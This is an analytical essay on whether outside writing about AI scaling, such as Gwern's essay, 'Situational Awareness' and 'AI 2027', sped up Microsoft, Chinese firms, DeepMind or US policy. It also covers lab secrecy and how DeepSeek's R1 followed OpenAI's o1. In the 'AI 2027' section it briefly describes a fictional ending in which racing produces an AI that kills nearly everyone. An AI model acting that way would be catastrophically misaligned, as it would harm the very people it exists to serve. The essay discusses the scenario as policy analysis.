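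A few months later Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs" (the chips used for training). The head of Microsoft's AI research had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough. Nadella wrote, in an email quoted by TechCentral.ie, that he couldn't tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft get ahead, but he still invested a year and a half later.

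A rival lab's paper helped convince a senior executive at Microsoft, a slower competitor, although he was an engineer who was already looking for such problems. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, Scott said that in 2017 his job was to look for things Microsoft would regret not doing two or three years later. He said slow progress on AI was at the top of his list, and that the BERT paper then crystallised this concern.

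Scott (2019), in *Thoughts on OpenAI*, an email to Nadella and Microsoft's cofounder Bill Gates, wrote that Microsoft took about six months to train a copy of BERT because its computing infrastructure wasn't adequate, even though Google had published the design and the largest version had only 340 million parameters. By then Google had had a year to put BERT into its products and move on to larger models.

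Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of question answering that Microsoft tracked, and Scott found Gmail's automatic completion "scarily good". He thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. He also admitted he had been wrong to dismiss OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain when they were competing at games, because they had used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

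Most of the email is redacted, but the visible part doesn't mention a scaling paper. Its strongest evidence was also unavailable to outsiders. A blogger could have read the BERT paper, but couldn't have known how long Microsoft's engineers had struggled with BERT or what the company's private comparisons with Google showed.

Nadella forwarded the email the same day to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, calling it a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Confino (2024), in *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*, credits the exchange with ultimately starting Microsoft's AI investment. Nadella's wording suggests that he already wanted the deal and thought the email would help explain it to Hood.

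This looks very much like the synthesis and endorsement that critics of outside commentators describe. Scott combined a published paper, a failed attempt to copy it quickly and some worrying product scores, and vouched for what they meant. The email supports the critics' view of how decisions get made, but it doesn't show that an outsider could have done what Scott did, since he had better evidence than an outsider would and his readers had good reason to trust him.

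It also didn't persuade everyone who read it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*, reports that Nadella recalled Gates telling him he would "burn this billion dollars". According to Nadella's deposition, Gates wanted Microsoft to develop its own AI instead of investing in OpenAI. Gates seems to have doubted OpenAI as an investment more than he doubted AI. Nadella said it was not that hard to convince people that the area was important.

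Scott also had a commercial reason for wanting large language models. When he worked at Google, a team would build a model for one purpose, such as predicting which advertisements people would click, and had to justify the whole cost by that one use. A single language model could translate, judge the tone of a review and do many other tasks, so a company could spread the cost across all of them. The scaling laws only predict a model's loss, so an executive could accept them and still not know what the model would be used for.

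### Did Nadella read the scaling laws?

Nadella has since given several accounts of what convinced him. In October 2025 he told the talk show TBPN that Altman had come to him in 2019 and said that scaling worked. He also mentioned "the scaling laws paper", which he attributed to Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, but said he was "a little hazy" about when he had read it. In Latent Space's *Satya Nadella* (2026), he said he got into all this when the scaling laws paper excited him. But in a WIRED interview quoted by OnMSFT, he said he became a believer when OpenAI's models advanced to GPT-3 and turned out to be good at writing code.

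The scaling-law paper by Kaplan and colleagues can't have prompted Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, because it came out six months later. TBPN Digest nevertheless wrote in *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), its summary of the interview, that Altman cited the paper to Nadella in 2019. In the transcript, Nadella says only that Altman told him scaling worked, and then tries to remember when he read the paper.

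Nadella may be thinking of a different paper. Sutskever did not co-write the scaling-law paper, but he and Amodei both co-wrote OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, which came out in February 2019 and showed that larger models did better on a range of tasks. Or Nadella may have seen results that OpenAI had not yet published. Scott remembers that when the two companies made their first deal, OpenAI already had a careful analysis of how its models' abilities would grow with scale, and experiments that supported its forecasts. If Cottier is right that GPT-3 finished training in October 2019, OpenAI was confident enough to act on such forecasts before it published the scaling laws.

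Under either explanation, Microsoft got the argument for scale directly from OpenAI. A lab that needs a billion dollars has good reason to explain its curves to possible investors, answer their questions and show them unpublished work. Outside essays add very little to what those investors learn from the lab.

But OpenAI had no reason to do the same for a company it saw as a competitor. If outside commentary matters, it is more likely to do so at companies that no lab is courting.

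OpenAI's own pitch didn't always work, either. Quartz (2026) reports that Nadella testified at the Musk trial that other potential investors had passed. Some had objections that an essay on scaling would not have answered. One of TBPN's hosts said he knew investors who had turned OpenAI down because of its complicated structure, with a nonprofit in control.

Products influenced Microsoft's later investments more than papers did. Nadella told TBPN that the step from $1 billion to $10 billion probably began with GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on OpenAI's technology, which he first saw in 2021. OpenAI's Mira Murati testified that by 2022 Altman was telling employees that the company had to reach $100 million in revenue to justify Microsoft's next investment.

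Nadella also said that Microsoft had committed all its money before ChatGPT became a success. GeekWire gives a slightly different chronology, in which Microsoft and OpenAI began negotiating in the summer of 2022 and Microsoft invested the $10 billion in late January 2023, about eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT can't have started those talks, but it may have made the deal easier to conclude.

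### China before and after ChatGPT

Chinese researchers responded to GPT-3 well before ChatGPT. Cottier's list of GPT-3-like models includes Yuan 1.0, from the server manufacturer Inspur, and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. State-backed institutes such as Peng Cheng Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence supported projects of this kind with money and computing power. Search data also suggest a lot of interest, since GPT-3 made up about nine times as large a share of searches in China as in the United States. (The data appear to come from Google, which most people in mainland China can't easily use, so the searchers were probably an unusually technical group.)

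ChatGPT spread the interest well beyond researchers, even though OpenAI didn't offer it in China. Gordon (2023), writing from Hong Kong in January, described conference speakers and audiences wondering how it might change China's technology industry. By August, Fortune (2023) reported that Chinese technology companies were rushing to offer substitutes. Baidu had unveiled a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March and was still testing it.

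Baidu is the clearest case of a company that knew about scale and waited. Its researchers published power laws in 2017, and it had trained a large language model before ChatGPT existed. After ChatGPT's release, Baidu unveiled a rival in less than four months, which suggests that its engineers already knew most of what they needed and could have learned very little from an outside essay.

But Baidu may have held back because it expected government scrutiny, rather than because it doubted scale. Beijing reportedly shut down the workarounds Chinese developers had built to reach ChatGPT, and state media called them a potential "helping hand" for the US government. A company that expects such scrutiny has good reason to be cautious about releasing a chatbot.

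### What a product could show

ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. By late January 2023 it was serving 6 million people a day, the most OpenAI could handle, and had turned away 50 million who tried to sign up. Altman described it as a research preview that used existing technology. So rival companies could learn little about scaling from ChatGPT that they couldn't already have known, and its effect on their leaders is evidence that the persuading effect can be very large.

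That supports the worry about outside commentary, though less than it might seem to. It shows that executives can have the facts for years without acting on them. But ChatGPT's release also showed that an enormous number of people wanted to use a chatbot, which neither the scaling papers nor any essay about them could have established in 2020. An executive could have understood the papers and still waited for evidence of demand.

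Timing matters as well. ChatGPT came 30 months after the GPT-3 paper. Suppose that five companies were going to wait for ChatGPT before investing, and that an essay published in November 2020 could have persuaded them to start immediately. Success would have gained 24 months per company, four times the six months assumed earlier. With the cautious figures for an essay's chances, 2% for being the deciding source and 10% for changing the decision, the expected acceleration is

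$$5 \times 0.02 \times 0.10 \times 24 = 0.24 \text{ competitor-months}$$

The same essay published in October 2022 could have sped up each company by only about one month, for a total of 0.01. Commentary could therefore speed up competitors the most soon after GPT-3, when the demonstrations had made the argument plausible but no product had yet ended the debate.

But the longer those companies waited, the harder they must have been to persuade. They had access to the papers, many of them had engineers who understood the papers, and they could watch the demonstrations on Twitter. If an essay had only a 1% chance of persuading such a company, the figure for November 2020 falls to 0.024 competitor-months. The chance would have been higher at a company like Microsoft in 2019, where Scott, a senior engineer, was already convinced and needed to persuade the finance department. He might have found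 an essay useful as an attachment, though judging by the unredacted part of his email, he managed without one.

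## Can any decision be traced to outside writing?

Evidence that outside writing influenced a decision is seldom direct. More often, someone recalls years later that an essay impressed them, or a committee recommends something that an essayist recommended first. If Kevin Scott had attached a blog post to his 2019 email, and Nadella had forwarded both to his finance chief, that would be good evidence that the post influenced a billion-dollar decision.

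### What would count as a trace

A decision-maker's own testimony is the most obvious evidence, but it is unreliable because people are bad at remembering what changed their minds. Nadella, for example, was uncertain about dates for the scaling-law paper. People may also remember the essay that put a belief into words and forget the events that had already partly convinced them. They may even exaggerate the influence of an obscure essay from 2020, because having been persuaded by it would mean they recognized the importance of scaling early.

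An internal document written at the time of a decision doesn't rely on later memory. Its writer may still have been collecting arguments for a decision the boss had already made, as Scott perhaps was. Companies also rarely release such documents unless a court makes them.

Governments publish more, so a researcher can look for citations in official texts. A citation shows that whoever drafted the text knew of the work. But officials often choose a policy first and look for support afterwards, and they may prefer to cite a journal even if they got the idea from a blog. A document's presence in an official archive shows even less. For example, the website of Prince William County, Virginia, has a redacted copy of *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a private report that urges Washington to protect AI research from Chinese spies. Somebody evidently thought the county should have it,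 but that doesn't mean anyone there acted on it.

Timing can help show that an essay influenced a decision if the decision closely followed the essay and no larger event explains it, but in AI there is nearly always a larger event. For example, anyone who changed their mind in the spring of 2023 had certainly heard of ChatGPT, even if they might also have been reading essays.

### "The Scaling Hypothesis"

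Kaplan and colleagues had left open whether a lower loss would make models better at tasks people care about. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* went beyond the GPT-3 paper by offering a reason to think it would.

His argument concerns a model that predicts text one character at a time. He measured its error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Learning which letters are common brings the error down to about 5 bits per character. At about 2 bits, the model has learned words and some grammar, and its sentences are starting to make sense. People get to about 0.7 bits. To match them, the model has to stop making mistakes that only knowledge or reasoning can prevent, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer.

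Each of these mistakes is rare, so correcting it barely changes the average. Gwern estimated that always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, improves a model by less than 0.02 bits per character. Small improvements late in training could therefore reflect large improvements in understanding. He admitted that this argument alone had never convinced him, because it seemed too much like a magic trick, but GPT-3 changed his mind.

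Gwern also gave cost estimates that an executive could use. Models with trillions of parameters would need thousands of chips and perhaps $10 million to $100 million. Going 100 times beyond GPT-3 would cost at most about a hundredth of the Manhattan Project. He thought that OpenAI's rivals had the money and the hardware, and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". Critics who worry that outside commentary could persuade labs to scale up make the same diagnosis.

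One of his calculations seems to contain a mistake. The GPT-3 paper gives the loss as

$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

with compute $C$ in petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, for a loss of 1.73, and a model with a thousand times the compute would reach 1.24. Gwern compared the 1.73 with about 3.3 for GPT-2 and concluded that GPT-3 had halved the loss. But he got 3.3 by taking the base-2 logarithm of 10, while GPT-3's figure uses natural logarithms. In the same units GPT-2's loss is $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, so GPT-3 reduced it by about a quarter. (Even this comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different test texts.)

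The slip makes scaling look better than it was, but it would help trace the essay's influence. Someone who wrote in an investment memo that GPT-3 had halved GPT-2's loss had probably read Gwern, or someone else who had read him. Citing the scaling curves alone would not show this, because the writer could have found them in many places.

Gwern wrote the essay out of irritation at people who dismissed GPT-3, and he didn't expect it to influence companies. He doubted that many organisations would change their approach to research, let alone start an arms race, and he thought DeepMind would never bet the company on one idea. In late October 2020 he pointed out that nobody had yet published another model close to GPT-3's size. About two months later DeepMind finished training Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3. Gwern was one of the most attentive outside observers, but when he tried to work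 out who still needed convincing, he misjudged one of the most important companies.

### Careers and budgets

Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Google when he gave the interview, gave the clearest testimony that Gwern's essay changed what somebody did. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had been a consultant at McKinsey and did his own robotics research from 10 pm to 2 am. After reading the essay, he became "completely scaling-pilled" and decided that the way to solve robotics was to scale up models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. He got free use of Google's chips through a grant programme and asked questions online about how to train such models efficiently. James Bradbury, then at Google, noticed the questions and contacted him. Google hired Douglas as a kind of experiment in pairing an enthusiastic newcomer with excellent engineers.

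Douglas names the essay without prompting and describes a specific change in his research, so he is probably right that it mattered. But he was also reading papers every night and might have reached the same conclusion from those. Google already had the chips, the grant programme and an employee looking for people like him.

His story shows an effect on one career, which is much smaller than an effect on a company's budget. If a recruit does ten times as much as the average member of a 500-person project, he adds about 2% to its output. The project then finishes a year's work about a week sooner, which is about a quarter of a competitor-month. These figures are illustrative and generous, and they assume Google would have hired nobody else in his place. Persuading an executive to start the project a year earlier would have about fifty times the effect.

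The essay also circulated among investors. In an April 2023 tweet preserved on the link-sharing site upcarta, Matt Clifford, a British investor who later advised the UK government on AI, wrote that he had probably shared the essay more than any other post. This shows how an outsider's argument can reach people with money and influence. But he mentioned no resulting investment or policy in the tweet, and by then anyone he sent the essay to had been able to try ChatGPT for months.

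Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, makes a stronger claim. In his introduction, which Gwern Branwen reproduces on his own site in *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, he credits Gwern with having "deeply influenced the people building AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking.) Patel knows many of those people, so his opinion is worth something, but hosts tend to introduce their guests generously. Later in the conversation, Gwern told him that unless someone holds one of a few key roles or works at a frontier lab, their influence "rounds off to 0". Gwern was encouraging people to write so that future models would learn from them, so the remark suggests he had a low opinion of what outsiders can do by other means, though he wasn't quite denying that his essay had mattered.

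Other people came to believe in scaling without being persuaded by an essay. The blog New Savanna quotes a former computer-vision researcher at Oxford who had spent months building clever assumptions about images into his models. In early 2021 a simple system beat his approach because its makers had used far more compute. He spent an afternoon walking around a park in shock and ended up convinced. The defeat led him to look for earlier arguments, and he found that the roboticist Hans Moravec had argued for the importance of raw computing power in 1976, 45 years before.

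Gwern Branwen does not credit his own essay in his history of the period. Looking back after two years in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen (2022) recalled that opinion of GPT-3 had turned about six months after the paper, once people had seen months of impressive samples. Yet in 2022 he thought the overwhelming majority of researchers still had no interest in scaling.

He also predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In a later note he called this his most important mistake, because ChatGPT had been a "Sputnik moment" that panicked them into giving that access. He added that ordinary people don't know in advance what will convince them. If that is also true of executives, an essayist is unlikely to know which argument will persuade them.

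### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that the US government would end up running something like a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, and that the labs had to protect their secrets from China. He estimated that developers were increasing compute about threefold each year and that better algorithms had the effect of about another threefold increase. Together, these raised what he called effective compute about tenfold a year. His argument was a synthesis of public trends, including Epoch's estimates, that drew a conclusion for officials and investors.

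The best evidence that the essay influenced investors is the fund Aschenbrenner started and named after it. By August 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, according to the Wall Street Journal. Many of the later backers presumably knew of the essay and liked it. But the first backers can't have been responding to its publication, because Aschenbrenner already named them in its introductory material. They included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of Stripe, and they were backing a man whose views they already knew. A fund that buys shares from other investors also gives no money directly to the companies, so its effect on any slower competitor is indirect.

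In September 2024 Ivanka Trump publicly recommended the essay. She held no office, but her father became president again four months later, and he may listen more to his family than to most official reports. The essay could plausibly have influenced his decisions through her, but only testimony from inside the administration, or a document, could show whether it did.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

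A more formal recommendation came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations between the two countries. Its annual report, published on 19 November 2024, made 32 recommendations, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. The first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, a post in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, described the Commission as well respected in Washington and said the recommendation immediately got the attention of AI policy researchers.

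The case for Aschenbrenner's influence depends on timing and resemblance. Five months earlier, he had said that the government would need such a project and had given the same reason, competition with China. *America's Superintelligence Project* adds that Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years and that it reached the mainstream with his essay. This opinion about how the idea became well known doesn't show what the commissioners had read.

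The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also too common to trace to one source. Gwern used it in 2020, when he asked how anyone could talk seriously about a military Manhattan Project for AI while the US military wouldn't let its developers use standard AI software. An annual report takes most of a year to prepare, so the commissioners may have been interested in AGI before June.

The commissioners had other reasons to recommend a Manhattan Project approach to AI. eWeek's *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* described the Commission as known for rather extreme policies on competing with China. It also noted that Sam Altman and Elon Musk thought AGI could arrive as early as 2025, so a commissioner could have found a reason for urgency in what the heads of the labs were saying. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was an adviser to the chief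 executive of Palantir, a software company that sells to the military. He told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, a view that doesn't depend on scaling laws.

Aschenbrenner probably made it easier to talk about AGI and the Manhattan Project together in Washington. But the timing and wording of the Commission's recommendation would look much the same if no commissioner had read his essay. Testimony from a commissioner, or a draft that used his estimates, would be much stronger evidence. The Commission can only advise Congress, so even a proven link would connect the essay to a recommendation, not to spending.

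Aschenbrenner put the essay online for free, so anyone in Beijing who followed American AI policy could have read it. But it can't have given China its interest in AGI, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had already made AGI its stated aim when it was founded in 2023. The American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022, gave Chinese officials a more concrete reason to think they were in a competition. If any American text did alarm Beijing in 2024, it is more likely to have been the Commission's report than an essay, because Congress had set up the Commission.

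### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027" in April 2025 with Scott Alexander and three others. It describes a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research, with a Chinese rival close behind. In one ending, both sides keep racing and the AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down and keep control. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented it as a forecast and said they weren't recommending either course.

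In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, an earlier guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

That is good evidence that outside writing can reach the top of a government within weeks, without passing through a technical paper, but poor evidence that the writing changed anything. Vance had already told an international summit in Paris that February, two months before "AI 2027" appeared, that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the future of AI. In July 2025 the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which fits that speech. The speech makes it more likely that Vance read "AI 2027" and kept the view he already had, though the interview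 and the plan alone might suggest that it had made the administration keener to race.

### Companies and governments

Outside writing probably has a better chance of influencing governments than companies. Few ministers have engineers who can check a scaling curve. They rely on briefings, reports and the press, and are more likely to read about scaling in The Economist, which has used Epoch's work, than in a technical paper. Governments also took up AI later than companies did, so at any given date more of them were still undecided.

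However, influence on governments is also easier to see. A congressional commission publishes its recommendations and a vice president gives interviews, while Microsoft's reasoning became public only through lawsuits. Known examples will therefore overrepresent governments, even if essays affect companies equally.

Official words are also a long way from a funded programme. Suppose there is a 25% chance that Aschenbrenner's essay was decisive for the Commission's recommendation. Suppose too that there is a 4% chance that the recommendation leads to a programme a year earlier than would otherwise have happened. The expected acceleration is

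$$0.25 \times 0.04 \times 12 = 0.12 \text{ competitor-months}$$

This is small, but the competitor in question is the US government, which can spend more than any company and can also change the law. If one month of a government programme matters as much as ten months of a company's, the essay's effect is equivalent to 1.2 competitor-months. (Both probabilities are guesses, and so is the factor of ten.)

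### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics worry less about what people learn about scaling from this writing than about what they come to believe about their rivals. In a 2025 paper, "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues that Americans have described a race with China to build superintelligence despite thin evidence that China is racing, and that such talk could help create the race. In 2018, he and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned that the rhetoric of an AI race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing.

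A simple game shows how this could happen. The numbers below are illustrative, and measure how good each outcome is for the United States.

| | China holds back | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States holds back | 4 | 0 |
| United States races | 3 | 2 |

The best result is for both to hold back, and the worst is to hold back alone. If American officials think there is a probability $q$ that China is racing, holding back is worth $4(1-q)$ to them on average, and racing is worth $3(1-q) + 2q$. Racing is the better choice when

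$$3 - q > 4 - 4q, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Suppose officials put $q$ at 25%, and an alarming essay raises their estimate to 40%, so they start to race. If Chinese officials have similar preferences, they see this and race too. Both countries now get 2 instead of 4, and the essayist appears to have been right.

The argument holds only if both governments prefer mutual restraint to winning. If racing alone were worth 5 to each, both would race whatever they believed about the other, and essays about the other side's intentions would make no difference. It also matters whether the essayist is right. If China is already racing, a warning raises the American result from 0 to 2, which is essentially Aschenbrenner's defence. He thought that superintelligence was coming, that China would compete for it, and that officials who learned this late would make worse decisions under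 more pressure.

"AI 2027" has a different defence, because one of its endings is a warning about racing. If racing leads to an AI that kills everyone, both figures in the bottom row of the table should be about 0, and holding back is never the worse choice. An official who accepted the whole story would therefore be less inclined to race. The danger is that he remembers that China was close behind but doesn't believe the ending, so he raises his estimate of $q$ and leaves the rest of the table unchanged. Vance's answer about a pause is what such a reader would say, though his speech in Paris suggests that he would have given it without reading "AI 2027".

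Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is hard to test for the same reason that Aschenbrenner's influence is. Politicians compared AI to an arms race long before 2024, and chip restrictions or a successful Chinese model can persuade officials that a race exists even if nobody writes an essay about it. The criticism is also narrow, because promoting a race is separate from explaining scaling. Gwern explained the scaling hypothesis mostly without mentioning China, and a person can promote a race while knowing nothing about scaling laws.

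### How much an absent trace proves

None of the testimony about "The Scaling Hypothesis" concerns a company's budget. Before treating that as evidence that the essay never affected one, it helps to ask how likely such an effect would be to leave a public trace. Let $p$ be the probability, before anyone looks, that an essay influenced a particular decision. Let $t$ be the probability that a real influence would leave a trace that a search would find. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

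$$p' = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

If $p$ starts at 30% and $t$ is 90%, finding nothing lowers $p$ to 4%, which nearly settles the matter. If $t$ is only 20%, $p$ falls to 26%.

Microsoft comes closest to a case with a high $t$, because so many of its executives' emails are public. No outside essay appears in the visible part of Scott's email, which is some evidence against outside influence, even though most of the email is redacted. There is no comparable collection for Google in 2020 or 2021, so the lack of any mention there is much weaker evidence.

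The value of $t$ is probably lowest for the kind of influence that worries critics most. An engineer might read an essay and repeat its argument to her manager, who repeats it to a director, who puts it to the board. If each of the three mentions the source half the time, the board has a one-in-eight chance of hearing about the essay. If $t$ is one in eight, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability from 30% to about 27%.

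## Does the argument hold when labs withhold their results?

The argument that outside discussion adds little depends on the labs having already published whatever an outsider might say. This was roughly true from 2018 to 2022. Since then the leading labs have published much less about how they train their models. In 2026 they began publishing measurements of how fast they are progressing and how much of their research is now done by AI.

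### What the labs stopped publishing

OpenAI left the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method out of its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. It cited competition and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that competition mattered more at the time, though he expected that to change.

The GPT-4 Technical Report still contained a scaling law. OpenAI had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. But OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so a reader could see that the extrapolation worked without learning how much compute any of the models had used.

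In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had also made it harder for its researchers to publish, and was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Six months is also Ben Cottier's best guess for how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind.

At the end of 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers of language models would, on average, publish less each year. He estimated that knowing all of GPT-3's training settings would save someone copying it about 8% of the compute, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. If OpenAI had published its training code as well, by his estimate EleutherAI's volunteers would have finished about two months sooner, but Meta only about two weeks sooner. So a rich company loses little by not having the details. It gains more from knowing that a method works, which a lab can't hide while selling the product.

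According to a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets (relayed in Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

### What still appears openly

Other developers kept publishing scaling laws. In January 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a study of how to divide compute between model size and data. It found that the best split depends on the quality of the data. On DeepSeek's newest data, the best use of ten times the compute was to train a model about 3.3 times larger on 3.0 times as much text. On an earlier, poorer version of the data, the figures were 2.8 and 3.5. Data quality may partly explain why Kaplan and colleagues and, later, Hoffmann and colleagues had found different splits, since the two groups used different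 text.

In October 2025 researchers at Meta and several universities published a similar study of reinforcement learning, the training by reward behind reasoning models. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, and fitted the share of problems solved, $R$, to an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before this training starts, $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score climbs. Some choices of method raised the ceiling, while many others only helped the model reach it sooner. A developer who knows this can fit the curve to a short run and drop a method with a low ceiling before starting a long one. The researchers did this themselves and correctly predicted the course of a 100,000-chip-hour run.

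In 2026, a company that wants to learn how scaling works can still read a good deal about it, but not what the leading labs have found at the largest scale.

### Repeating, correcting and inferring

The argument that outside discussion is redundant applies to only one of at least three kinds of commentary. A writer who repeats a published result tells competitors nothing they couldn't have read themselves, so any harm has to come from persuasion. A writer who corrects or extends a published result adds something the lab did not say, and one who infers what a lab has withheld may be the only public source for it.

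Epoch's 2024 replication of Chinchilla is a good example of a correction. Epoch tested the formula for loss that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted. They did not publish their data, so Epoch recovered most of it from the coloured points in one of their charts. The published formula fitted these points badly. Its confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Epoch's own fit was

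$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

Epoch's correction makes a large difference to anyone who uses the formula to plan. For Chinchilla's budget, the original version gives a best size of about 32 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens. Epoch's version gives 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly what DeepMind had built. Rounding in the printed exponents slightly exaggerates the difference; Hoffmann and colleagues' own chart put the best size for a similar budget at 40 billion. Epoch's version also halves Chinchilla's predicted advantage over Gopher, from about 0.06 to 0.03. One of the original researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early.

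Epoch's correction provided new information, since the error had gone uncorrected for two years. A company that trusted the formula would have trained models that were too small, and the correction would have kept it from repeating the mistake. But a company that followed the simpler advice of 20 tokens per parameter was already right, and any lab that could afford a large run could also afford to fit its own curve. The correction therefore told competitors a little, but probably didn't persuade any of them to start training large models.

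### Ord's reading of an unlabelled chart

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, tried to infer how well reinforcement learning scales from what OpenAI had revealed. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts showing that the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used to produce each answer. OpenAI had removed the numbers from both compute axes, but the axes were logarithmic, so Ord could still measure the slopes.

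The line for reinforcement learning was half as steep. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times more training raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. The results OpenAI showed for its next model, o3, were roughly consistent with this.

Ord then compared this with pretraining, the ordinary training on text. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Earlier research suggested that a hundredfold increase in training has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in thinking.

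| Improvement | Extra compute for thinking | Extra compute for reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Labs could at first scale up reinforcement learning with little extra compute, because they started from almost none. If it uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, raising it tenfold increases total training compute by only about 9%. Once it uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase takes the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times as much. Judging by a chart from xAI, its model Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded that the period when reinforcement learning produced gains for little extra compute was nearly over.

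This is a lot to rest on a few charts and one competition. The Meta study also found that the curve depends on the method, so a slope measured for o1 may not hold for a better recipe. Still, nobody else outside the labs seems to have published the result, although xAI's chart had been public for three months. Ord found this puzzling himself. One reader told him that someone else would have done it soon if he hadn't, and another asked who that would have been. (He assumed that people inside the labs had worked out much of it.)

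So Ord may have been the only source for a slower competitor with no reinforcement-learning programme of its own. In the formula for competitor-months, $s$ was close to 1 for anyone who needed the result. But an outsider can reveal something new about scaling and slow investment down. A finance director who read Ord's result would have learned that the next big improvement would cost far more than the last, which is a reason to wait.

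### o1 and R1

The release of o1 also tests how much protection partial secrecy gives. OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024. The company disclosed the model's scores, that reinforcement learning had taught it to reason in writing, and that its performance improved with more training and more thinking. OpenAI hid the algorithm and the amount of compute. Except in a few examples, it also hid the reasoning and showed users a summary instead. It said that in deciding to hide the reasoning it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of trouble.

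DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1, it released R1, with parameters that anyone could download and a paper explaining the method. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 79.2% for the full version of o1. Another Chinese company, Moonshot, published a comparable model and paper the same day.

The method was simpler than many people had expected. DeepSeek took a pretrained model, gave it problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without any worked examples of reasoning. DeepSeek then added some examples and further training to make the reasoning readable. DeepSeek had developed the training algorithm itself and published it in February 2024, seven months before o1 came out.

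DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's algorithm, and how much it got from o1 is unclear. It may have learned where to put its effort by seeing o1 succeed, much as GPT-3 spurred DeepMind's existing project. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, a technique called *distillation*. DeepSeek later said that it had not done so deliberately, but that its web data contained some text written by those models. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so nobody could have copied much of it directly.

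Amodei thought that hiding the reasoning had affected the public's response more than the science. In a passage that Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, quotes, he suspects that R1 attracted so much attention partly because it was the first model to show users its chain of thought. He considered DeepSeek's previous model, V3, the more interesting piece of engineering. (In the same essay he revealed that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Labs do give away such figures when they help to win an argument, in this case one about restricting chip sales to China.)

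During those 130 days, many outside writers tried to guess how o1 worked. Popular guesses were that OpenAI rewarded each step of the reasoning separately, or that the model searched a tree of possible steps as AlphaGo does. DeepSeek tried both methods and reported that neither had worked well for it, though it allowed that others might succeed with them.

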